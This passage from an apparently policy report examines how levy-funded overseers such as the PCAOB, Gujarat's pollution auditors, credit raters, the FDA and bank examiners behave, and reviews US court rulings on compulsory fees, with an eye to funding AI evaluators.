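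Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox examined auditors' work more directly in *Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?* (2017). When inspectors criticised a firm more often for its audits of clients' financial controls, the firm later judged more clients' controls to be inadequate, especially where the clients' accounts were wrong. The firm was therefore not merely trying to look tough to inspectors. Audit fees, the cost that managers complain about, also rose.

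The same two researchers had earlier found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients each left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these had generally been worse auditors than the firms that stayed. The board's inspections were only one of many changes the Act made, so the exits can't be attributed to inspections alone.

This evidence is better than any for paid intervenors, and it is mostly consistent. But it is about inspection rather than the fee, and a tax-funded board with the same powers might have done as well. The fee funded a large and expensive inspection programme for two decades without the board having to ask Congress for money each year.

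### The KPMG leak

In 2014 the board's inspectors made about twice as many criticisms of KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, as of its competitors. The next year KPMG hired a member of the board's staff who had helped inspect the firm. He brought confidential documents and told his new colleagues which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect that year.

A second inspector followed him to KPMG. A friend of hers who still worked at the board and wanted a job at the firm passed her the inspection plans for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff used them to review some of the chosen audits and improve the files before inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner exposed the scheme in early 2017 by reporting that she had learned in advance that inspectors would examine her audit. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors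 on training exams.

KPMG had no control over the inspectors' salaries while they worked for the board, but it could offer them their next jobs. Bak-Coleman warned of the same tie among AI evaluators, and a levy does not remove it. An overseer that needs people with recent industry experience can't avoid the problem entirely by hiring outsiders, but it can impose cooling-off periods and limit how many people know the inspection plans.

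The leak also shows how a firm benefits from knowing beforehand which audits will be inspected. Inspectors look at a small sample of a firm's audits and use it to judge the rest. If the firm improves only the audits in that sample, its inspection results improve while most of its audits stay the same.

### Who can remove the board's members

Congress first tried to protect the board from political pressure by making its members hard to dismiss. The SEC could remove them only for serious misconduct or failure to enforce the rules, after a formal hearing. The board published a report criticising Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, and opened an investigation into the firm. Beckstead and Watts and the Free Enterprise Fund, a non-profit to which it belonged, then challenged the arrangement, arguing that the whole board was unconstitutional.

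The challengers won part of the case. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), five of the nine Supreme Court justices objected to the board members' two layers of protection from removal. SEC commissioners could remove board members only for good cause, and both sides assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for good cause. A President who thought a board member was neglecting the job could therefore do nothing about it. The Court struck down only the board members' protection, so the board survived, but the SEC can now dismiss its members at will.

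The SEC has used this power under presidents of both parties. It removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021. In July 2025 Erica Williams resigned as chair after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) quotes Mark Koziel, the head of the AICPA, as saying that the SEC then invited applications for all five seats before all five were vacant. He called this a clear sign that the remaining members would probably have to leave.

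A later ruling weakened the other layer of protection. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The six-to-three decision overturned a precedent from 1935, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It lets the President remove the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). If the ruling applies to the SEC, as seems likely, a President can dismiss commissioners who refuse to dismiss a board member.

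### The 2025 attempt to abolish the board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and transferred its duties to the SEC. Senate Republicans planned to pass it through a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budgetary matters. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the PCAOB provision did not qualify. CFO Dive (2026) called the provision's removal from the bill a lifeline for the board.

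If the bill had abolished the board, the SEC could have continued its inspections, but the inspectors would have worked directly for an agency whose budget Congress sets every year. As with Britain's Consumer Focus, funding by a levy did not protect the board, which survived because of a rule about Senate procedure.

### Why automatic federal cuts apply to the fee

Under Section 109, the board's receipts are not "public monies of the United States" and Congress need not appropriate them. The federal government still withholds part of the board's budget each year. These automatic cuts, called sequestration, began in 2013 under a 2011 law after Congress failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit.

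The board objected that it was legally a private non-profit corporation and used no Treasury money. It also argued that the cuts would not reduce the federal deficit, because the withheld fees would stay in its own account. The Justice Department's *Sequestration of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Funds* (2013) rejected these arguments.

Its reasoning relied on definitions in the budget law. Sequestration applies to any account that has an identification number in the President's budget, unless Congress has exempted it. The White House budget office had listed the board there since 2003. The office considered the board's work and funding governmental, regardless of how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act described them. Congress had exempted dozens of other accounts by name, but not the board's. The law also covered any money that a federal statute allows a body to collect and spend, so it applied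 to the fees even though they never passed through the Treasury.

The board can use the withheld money the following year. Under the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), $22.8 million withheld in 2025 would become available in 2026, when the board would have to set aside 5.7% of its new budget, or $20.6 million. The $2.2 million difference went towards reducing the 2026 fee. When the budget is stable, the money released each year roughly covers the amount withheld that year.

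The first year of cuts is the hard one, because the board has no money withheld the previous year to release. In 2013 Daniel Goelzer, a former board member, warned in Accounting Today's *PCAOB and FASB Face Possible Budget Cuts from Sequester* that the cuts put core inspections at risk. The same article reported that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting standards and receives a similar fee, faced them too. To exempt a levy from general budget cuts, a legislature has to write the exemption into both the budget law and the law that creates the levy.

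### The 2026 budget

The SEC can influence the board's budget well before voting on it. An SEC rule published in the Federal Register (2006) set the timetable. For the 2026 budget, the board described its plans in March 2025 and received general guidance in reply. It then submitted a preliminary budget, discussed it with SEC staff in several meetings, and received a formal response in November. The board unanimously adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

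The result was a sharp change from 2025. Bramwell (2024), in *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*, gives the earlier budget and fees, and Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, gives the earlier salaries:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
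| Part charged to companies | $346.1 million | $280.3 million | −19.0% |
| Part charged to broker-dealers | $28.8 million | $25.7 million | −10.8% |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | About $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | About $317,000 | −42% |

The fee fell by about $69 million and the budget by less than $38 million. The board spent about $24 million less than planned in 2025, and the leftover money probably explains much of the difference. The lower fee therefore exaggerates the reduction in the board's work, and companies' bills could rise again even if spending doesn't.

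Atkins (2026) set out the case for the cuts in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*. He said that the fee "functions as a tax" on companies and broker-dealers, and that the SEC therefore had a duty to check that the board spent it well. He had voted against the board's 2007 budget because of its members' salaries, and thought lower pay better suited public service. He also wanted a new strategic plan that would return the board to its basic duties and remove needlessly complex rules.

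Christina Ho, a board member who was about to leave, argued for a deeper cut. She said that the board's budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that it had spent on average over 7% less than its budget since 2018. George Botic, the acting chair, defended the new budget more cautiously in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. He said that it was only 3.7% lower than what the board had actually spent in 2025. Staff numbers would fall from 864 to 817 over the year, but he said the board could still carry out all the inspections the law required.

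Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University and writes a newsletter about the industry, told CFO Dive that enforcement would suffer most. She saw the budget as one of several ways to weaken the board as a regulator without closing it. Kara Stein, another board member, defended paying private-sector salaries, which she said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows because the board has to regulate a complex profession. Her argument also applies to the staff, because the budget cut the salaries of the highest-paid employees too. Lower pay at the board makes jobs at accounting firms more tempting, as they were for the inspectors who leaked to KPMG.

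A reduction of 3.7% from actual spending is too small to prove McKenna right, and years of unspent money suggest that the board could absorb some cuts. By the figures above, cutting the five members' salaries saved only about $1.3 million, or roughly 3% of the reduction in the budget. The pay cut is important because it followed a statement by Atkins in July that he expected the SEC to consider members' pay when it reviewed the budget. Five months later, the members voted to reduce their pay for the first time since at least 2009.

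In the Free Enterprise Fund case, the Court decided that control over the board's budget did not give the SEC enough power over individual members. That may be right as constitutional law, since the SEC can't use a budget to dismiss one person, but controlling the budget is plainly an effective way to influence the whole board.

### The board's new direction

By June 2026 the board had a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported that Logothetis meant to revise the inspection programme and a new standard for firms' quality controls. The board also proposed to drop parts of the quality control rules it had adopted in 2024. One of those parts would have required the largest accounting firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

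Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board was preparing in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Investors can still comment on the board's proposals, but they would lose the office inside it whose job is to represent them. The board exists to protect investors, who have neither the accounting firms' expertise nor the SEC's power over the board's budget.

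In November, the board approved its plan for 2026 to 2030, under which it aims to detect bad audits faster and would concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This focus could direct limited staff to the worst cases, but it could also let careless auditors escape punishment until a client collapses, even though inspections are meant to catch poor work before investors lose money. The board's 2027 budget is $350 million, about 12% less than in 2025, and still needs the SEC's approval.

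## Studies of whether the source of payment changes what overseers find

A levy pays for the PCAOB's inspectors, but public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on whether the source of payment changes what an overseer reports comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Studies of credit ratings, drug approvals and bank examinations are harder to interpret, because the overseers they compare differ in more than their funding.

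### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits because it thought government inspections were failing. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

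The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. But auditors, factories and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. For the lower price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory review.

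The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the client-pays model. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, a lottery assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor that it had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised, so the plants paid nothing into it. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

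In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Repeat readings of one water pollutant had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, so an auditor who reported 28 where the engineers found 231 would have a gap of −1. Averaging tends to cancel out chance differences caused by daily changes in pollution, but not consistent under-reporting. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

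### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some client-pays plants without telling the auditors in advance. They found that 59% of readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only 7%. The auditors' figures clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

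The new system removed most of the false reporting, but not all of it:

| | Client-pays plants | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than engineers found compliance, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |

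The last row amounts to a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the fall, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them. These firms included 15 of the 34 active in the second year.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few client-pays plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, but the extreme readings were probably genuine, since those plants had histories of violations.

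The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Better information therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was already willing to act on it.

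The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up was incomplete.

### Why the experiment does not isolate pooled payment

Every plant under the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Some would probably have done little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee. Random assignment at the old fee would have given plants auditors who couldn't afford to take the measurements. If nobody checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings.

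The pool changed how much auditors were paid as well as who paid them. The flat fee was 21,000 rupees more than plants that paid their auditors directly reported paying, while the researchers estimated that proper travel, sampling and laboratory work would add about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. The higher fee therefore mainly made honest work affordable, and an average auditor who had previously measured nothing would not have profited from switching to it.

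The new system also included accuracy bonuses from the second year. When they began, the pollution that its auditors reported suddenly rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with reports from plants that paid their own auditors. The timing is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise them, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

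The evidence on repeat readings is more tentative, but it comes from plants that still chose and paid their auditors. When the engineers began visiting these plants, audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate there, probably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude. The method also works only if a second team can repeat the measurement within days, which is easier for wastewater than for a judgement about a company's accounts.

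### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The main US rating agencies once sold ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation for the switch is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had bought, an example of Olson's free-rider problem.

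For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose enough to erase the difference after S&P switched to charging issuers. Because the comparison was with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, it is unlikely that the bonds had simply become safer.

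Jiang and colleagues found increases in S&P's ratings only for bonds that were likely to earn it higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards in 1974 for a reason other than the change in who paid, ratings would probably have risen for all bonds. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, because people who plan to buy a bond benefit from a low rating that forces the issuer to offer more interest.

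The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer payment produces more reliable ratings than investor payment or government sponsorship. Its evidence includes the finding that, among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly. If the ratings implied default rates of 1% for one group and 5% for another, and the actual rates were 20% and 40%, the ranking would be correct but investors in both groups would have been badly misled.

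Duflo and colleagues cite two other comparisons that bear on the motive. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Issuers' fees supported both teams, so the source of money can't explain the difference in accuracy. Contact with customers might explain it, although the monitoring team may also have had more recent information.

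Higher ratings can bring an agency more business even when it raises them for technical reasons. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch, a smaller competitor, adjusted their scales for US municipal bonds, which raised many ratings. Both then earned larger fees and gained market share.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to reduce the pressure without changing who pays. He reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, so an agency would keep its fee for the work it had done even if the issuer disliked the rating. But the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

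### Drug user fees, deadlines and safety

Since 1992 drug companies have paid user fees that help fund the FDA's review of new medicines. A company can't take its application to a rival reviewer, and the fee doesn't depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. The fees expire unless Congress renews them every five years. The companies' influence comes through the terms of the programme, because the FDA negotiates performance targets with the industry before each renewal.

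The most important targets are deadlines. In 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept it at six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within these limits. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

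That before-and-after comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. The fees paid for more reviewers, the deadlines pressured them to finish, and AIDS patients had been demanding faster approvals since the 1980s. Congress could have hired the same reviewers with tax money and perhaps achieved similar speed.

Critics of the law worried that relying on drug companies for money would make the FDA less careful. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied the law's effect on drug safety with the medical professor Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan Zucker, using data on new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Approvals bunched in the two months before the review deadlines, and drugs approved then had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

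In 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that the odds of a drug later being withdrawn for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it just before a deadline. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because so few drugs are withdrawn. FDA officials disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and serious warnings.

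The main alternative explanation is that riskier drugs raise harder questions, so their reviews are more likely to last until the deadline. But the hardest cases should also be the most likely to miss the deadline, and drugs that got the additional time had fewer safety problems. This makes haste a more plausible explanation, though it doesn't rule out the alternative.

Companies owed fees whether the FDA approved their drugs just before a deadline or at another time, so Carpenter's comparison is evidence about deadlines rather than industry money. A tax-funded FDA might have made the same mistakes under the same deadlines. But the FDA accepted the deadlines as part of the deal that brought it the fees. A levy can remove a company's power to reward a favourable decision while still giving the industry influence over how long reviewers have to find a problem.

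### Bank supervisors and the fees they collect

US banks can choose a national charter or a state one. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State departments fund their examinations with fees from the banks, and larger banks pay more, but the two federal agencies don't charge these banks for examinations. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months.

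*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the rotation largely followed a fixed schedule, a bank in trouble couldn't pick the gentler examiner for that year. Only banks with a recent rating of 1 or 2 took part, so the comparison provides little evidence about banks already known to be weak.

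Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The average gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time. It was widest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal agency was in charge.

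The more generous ratings seem to have delayed action on real problems. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between federal and state ratings raised a bank's chance of later falling into serious difficulty by 40%. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure.

Whether fees caused the leniency is much less clear. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees each state collected, so they looked at bank size, which determines the fee. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 30% greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. A department protecting its income would produce this pattern, but the gap could also be greater because large banks employ more people, can switch charters more easily, or are harder for examiners to understand.

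The evidence was stronger for other explanations of the gap between state and federal agencies. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50%, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to endanger local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The leniency does not seem to come from examiners hoping for jobs at the banks, because examiners in the lenient states moved into the financial industry less often.

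The researchers' interpretation changed over time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, January 2012 version) attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (Agarwal, 2012), a summary on Agarwal's website, mentioned state departments' reliance on fees as a possible reason. The 2013 version of the paper instead emphasised local economies and limited resources, and treated the evidence on bank size as compatible with several explanations.

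*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) focuses on how bank supervisors are funded. Isolating the effect of fees requires comparing banks that pay different amounts but are otherwise alike, and such banks are hard to find because fees normally rise with size. Comparing countries raises a similar problem. In *Who Pays for Banking Supervision?*, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) found that public money was more common where the central bank supervised banks, and levies were more common where a separate authority did. Any difference in strictness between levy-funded and publicly funded supervisors could therefore come from the type of institution.

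### When one fee-funded supervisor replaced another

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, had a reputation for leniency. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS after its previous federal supervisors questioned its property appraisals and some of its riskier mortgages. The following year Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank also overseen by the OTS, became the largest bank failure in US history.

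Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis, and most of its banks moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *The death of a regulator* found that former OTS banks then faced stricter supervision and increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, contrary to the fear that stricter supervision would reduce lending.

The OCC also charges banks fees, so a switch from industry money to public money can't explain the stricter supervision. Dissatisfied banks had one fewer federal supervisor to choose from, which may have made it easier for the OCC to be strict. The OCC's staff and methods, and the lessons of the crisis, could also account for the change.

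### Choice, money, fear of losing a payer, and checks

These comparisons changed different things:

| Comparison | Who chose the overseer | Who paid | Could the payer leave? | Checks on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's two audit systems | Plant, then a lottery | Plant, then a central pool | Yes, then no | Weak, then repeat readings and bonuses |
| S&P before and after 1974 | Subscribing investors, then issuers | Investors, then issuers | Yes, in both periods | No known change |
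| Drugs approved just before a deadline and at other times | Law | Companies and taxpayers, in both cases | No, except by not applying | Less time for review near a deadline |
| State and federal bank examiners | Fixed rotation | Banks for state examiners, no examination charge for federal ones | A bank could switch to a national charter, costing the state its fees | Different training and resources |
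| OTS and its successor | Bank, through its charter | Banks, in both cases | Yes, but with fewer alternatives afterwards | New staff and methods |

None of these studies changed only the source of payment, so the case for pooled payment alone is weaker than the Gujarat results might suggest.

There is better evidence that overseers respond to the fear of losing a payer. S&P raised its ratings where expected fees were higher, and the same Gujarat auditors reported differently depending on whether the plant had hired them. In both cases the payer also chose the overseer, so the effects of choice and fear are hard to separate. Removing the payer's choice would address both, as long as the payer couldn't punish the overseer in another way, such as by lobbying for a lower levy.

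Accuracy checks are the only part of the Gujarat system that seems to have helped where clients still chose and paid their auditors. Auditors at those plants became more accurate once engineers started repeating their readings, and PCAOB inspections appear to have improved audits that companies still buy themselves. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would reproduce only part of the Gujarat system unless someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators and a second team repeated some of their tests.

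## US court rulings on compulsory fees, 1974 to 2025

A fund that assigns evaluators to AI developers has to collect money from developers who may not want to pay. US companies have challenged compulsory charges on four main grounds: that an agency's fee was really a tax, that Congress let someone else decide the amount, that the money bypassed the annual vote on spending, and that it paid for speech they opposed. The free-speech objection applies to states as well as the federal government. The Supreme Court's rulings on the other three concern limits on Congress and federal agencies, so on those points a state levy has to satisfy the state's own constitution instead.

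### When a fee is really a tax

In 1951 Congress passed a law that let federal agencies charge for their services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later used it to charge cable television companies 30 cents a year for each subscriber. The FCC set the fee to cover the cost of regulating cable, which it estimated at $1,145,400 a year, and expected to collect $1,145,000. With subscriptions at about $5 a month, the fee was half of one per cent of a typical company's subscription revenue.

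In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider what it charged cable companies. Justice William Douglas wrote that Congress may tax people without giving them anything in return, whereas a fee is charged for something the payer requests, such as permission to practise medicine or run a broadcasting station, and normally buys a benefit that other people don't share. Because the FCC existed mainly to protect the public, he reasoned, some of its spending must have benefited the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". The FCC could therefore charge cable companies for the value they received, but not for everything it spent on regulating them.

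The 1951 law also told agencies to consider the public interest when setting fees. Read literally, those words might have given agencies Congress's power to tax. The Supreme Court avoided that constitutional question by reading the law narrowly, so Douglas did not decide whether Congress could have authorised the full charge. In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, decided the same day, the Court rejected annual charges on electric utilities and larger gas companies because a fee requires the payer to have applied for something. An AI regulator relying on the 1951 law could therefore probably charge a developer for processing its licence application, but probably could not bill the whole industry for monitoring dangerous incidents.

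Congress can authorise the broader charge if it says so clearly. A 1986 law made pipeline companies pay the full cost of federal pipeline-safety programmes. Mid-America Pipeline was billed $53,023.52, or $6.41 for each of 8,272 miles, and sued. In *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the charge. It held that Congress must state clearly that it intends regulated firms to pay for work that benefits the public, and that the 1986 law did so. It also held that even if the charge were a tax, Congress's power to delegate it would not be subject to a stricter limit.

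The pipeline law also left the Department of Transportation little discretion. The department could charge only operators covered by two safety laws, had to base the charge on mileage, volume or revenue, and could spend the money only on administering those laws. Total charges could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work that year.

### Letting an agency or a private company calculate the amount

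Congress set no such ceiling for the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A 1996 law requires telephone companies to make contributions "sufficient" to support it. The FCC recalculates the charge every quarter:

company's contribution = company's projected revenue × (fund's projected expenses ÷ all contributors' projected revenue)

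In the first quarter of 2022, the fraction in brackets was 25.2%. A company expecting $100 million of revenue that quarter owed $25.2 million, which it could recover from its customers.

The non-profit Consumers' Research, a telephone company and several consumers challenged the charge, arguing that it was a tax and that Congress itself had to set the rate or cap the total. The Fifth Circuit appeals court found the scheme unconstitutional because Congress had given the FCC broad discretion and the FCC had relied on a private company to run the fund. The court thought the combination was unlawful even if each part was lawful by itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three.

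Justice Elena Kagan applied the usual test for delegation, which asks whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on its authority. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, since a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not order 500 pizzas. The word set a meaningful limit because Congress had also restricted what the FCC could fund. It had named the beneficiaries and required the services to be essential, affordable and already used by most households. The FCC could update the list of services as technology changed, within those criteria. A law that paid for testing AI models could probably let the tests change in the same way if it fixed their purpose.

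Kagan also rejected a special rule for taxes and called the distinction between taxes and fees "a morass". She pointed out that the challengers' rule would have let Congress authorize the FCC to collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but not an amount limited only by detailed criteria. It would also have endangered the charges that fund the Federal Reserve Board and the OCC. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Congress probably had to set a tax rate, though a cap might be enough. A cap could therefore help protect an AI levy if the Court changes its mind.

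The private company that runs the fund belongs to an association of telephone companies. It estimates the fund's costs, adds up the companies' revenue forecasts and collects the money. To decide whether the company had too much power, the Supreme Court compared the arrangement with two schemes for the coal industry. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law that let boards of coal companies propose prices, which a government agency then decided whether to approve.

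Kagan thought the fund's administrator was more like the coal boards that only made proposals. The FCC appoints the administrator's directors, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, and anyone harmed by the administrator's decisions can ask the FCC to review them. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates, but Kagan replied that they could not take effect without the FCC's approval, however readily it was given. A private body can therefore do most of the work of running a levy if a public agency keeps the final decision.

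Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but warned that delegating power to agencies whose heads the President can't dismiss at will raises further constitutional problems. In the Free Enterprise Fund case, the Court had already objected to the PCAOB's two layers of protection from dismissal. A federal AI fund with a similarly protected board would be open to the same challenge.

### Funding without an annual vote

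The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, takes its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings. Its director decides how much it needs, up to an inflation-adjusted cap that was about $734 million in 2022. Trade associations representing high-interest lenders sued after the CFPB restricted lenders' repeated attempts to withdraw payments from borrowers' accounts. They argued that the CFPB's funding violated the Constitution's requirement that money leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law".

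In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for stated purposes. The Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years, but sets no general time limit on other spending. The first Congresses let the customs service and the Post Office fund themselves from what they collected, with no end date. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan and three other justices noted that spending without periodic appropriations made up nearly two-thirds of the federal budget in 2022.

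A permanent levy can therefore survive a lawsuit, but Congress can still reduce it. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the CFPB's funding almost in half. The ruling also wouldn't have protected the FDA's payments to public participants, which the Fourth Circuit stopped in *Goyan* because Congress had not authorised them.

### Paying for speech the payer opposes

The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric used to enclose a newsletter with its bills. The newsletter contained political editorials as well as information about utilities, according to *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. TURN, the consumer group that now dominates California's intervenor compensation, objected that customers were paying to distribute the company's political views. The CPUC decided that the spare space in the envelopes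 belonged to customers and let TURN use it four times a year.

The Supreme Court struck down the CPUC's order in 1986 by five votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for four justices that the CPUC had forced the company to distribute its opponent's views, and had chosen TURN because TURN disagreed with the company. He added that a company may avoid controversial subjects if it knows its statements will give its critics free space.

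California defended the order partly as a way to help TURN raise money for its work in rate cases. Powell replied that the state could instead make utilities pay such groups' reasonable costs, which is what intervenor compensation does. His remark is not binding, because the case was about envelopes and only four justices signed the opinion. But it suggests that those justices saw an important difference between paying for a group's regulatory work and carrying its message.

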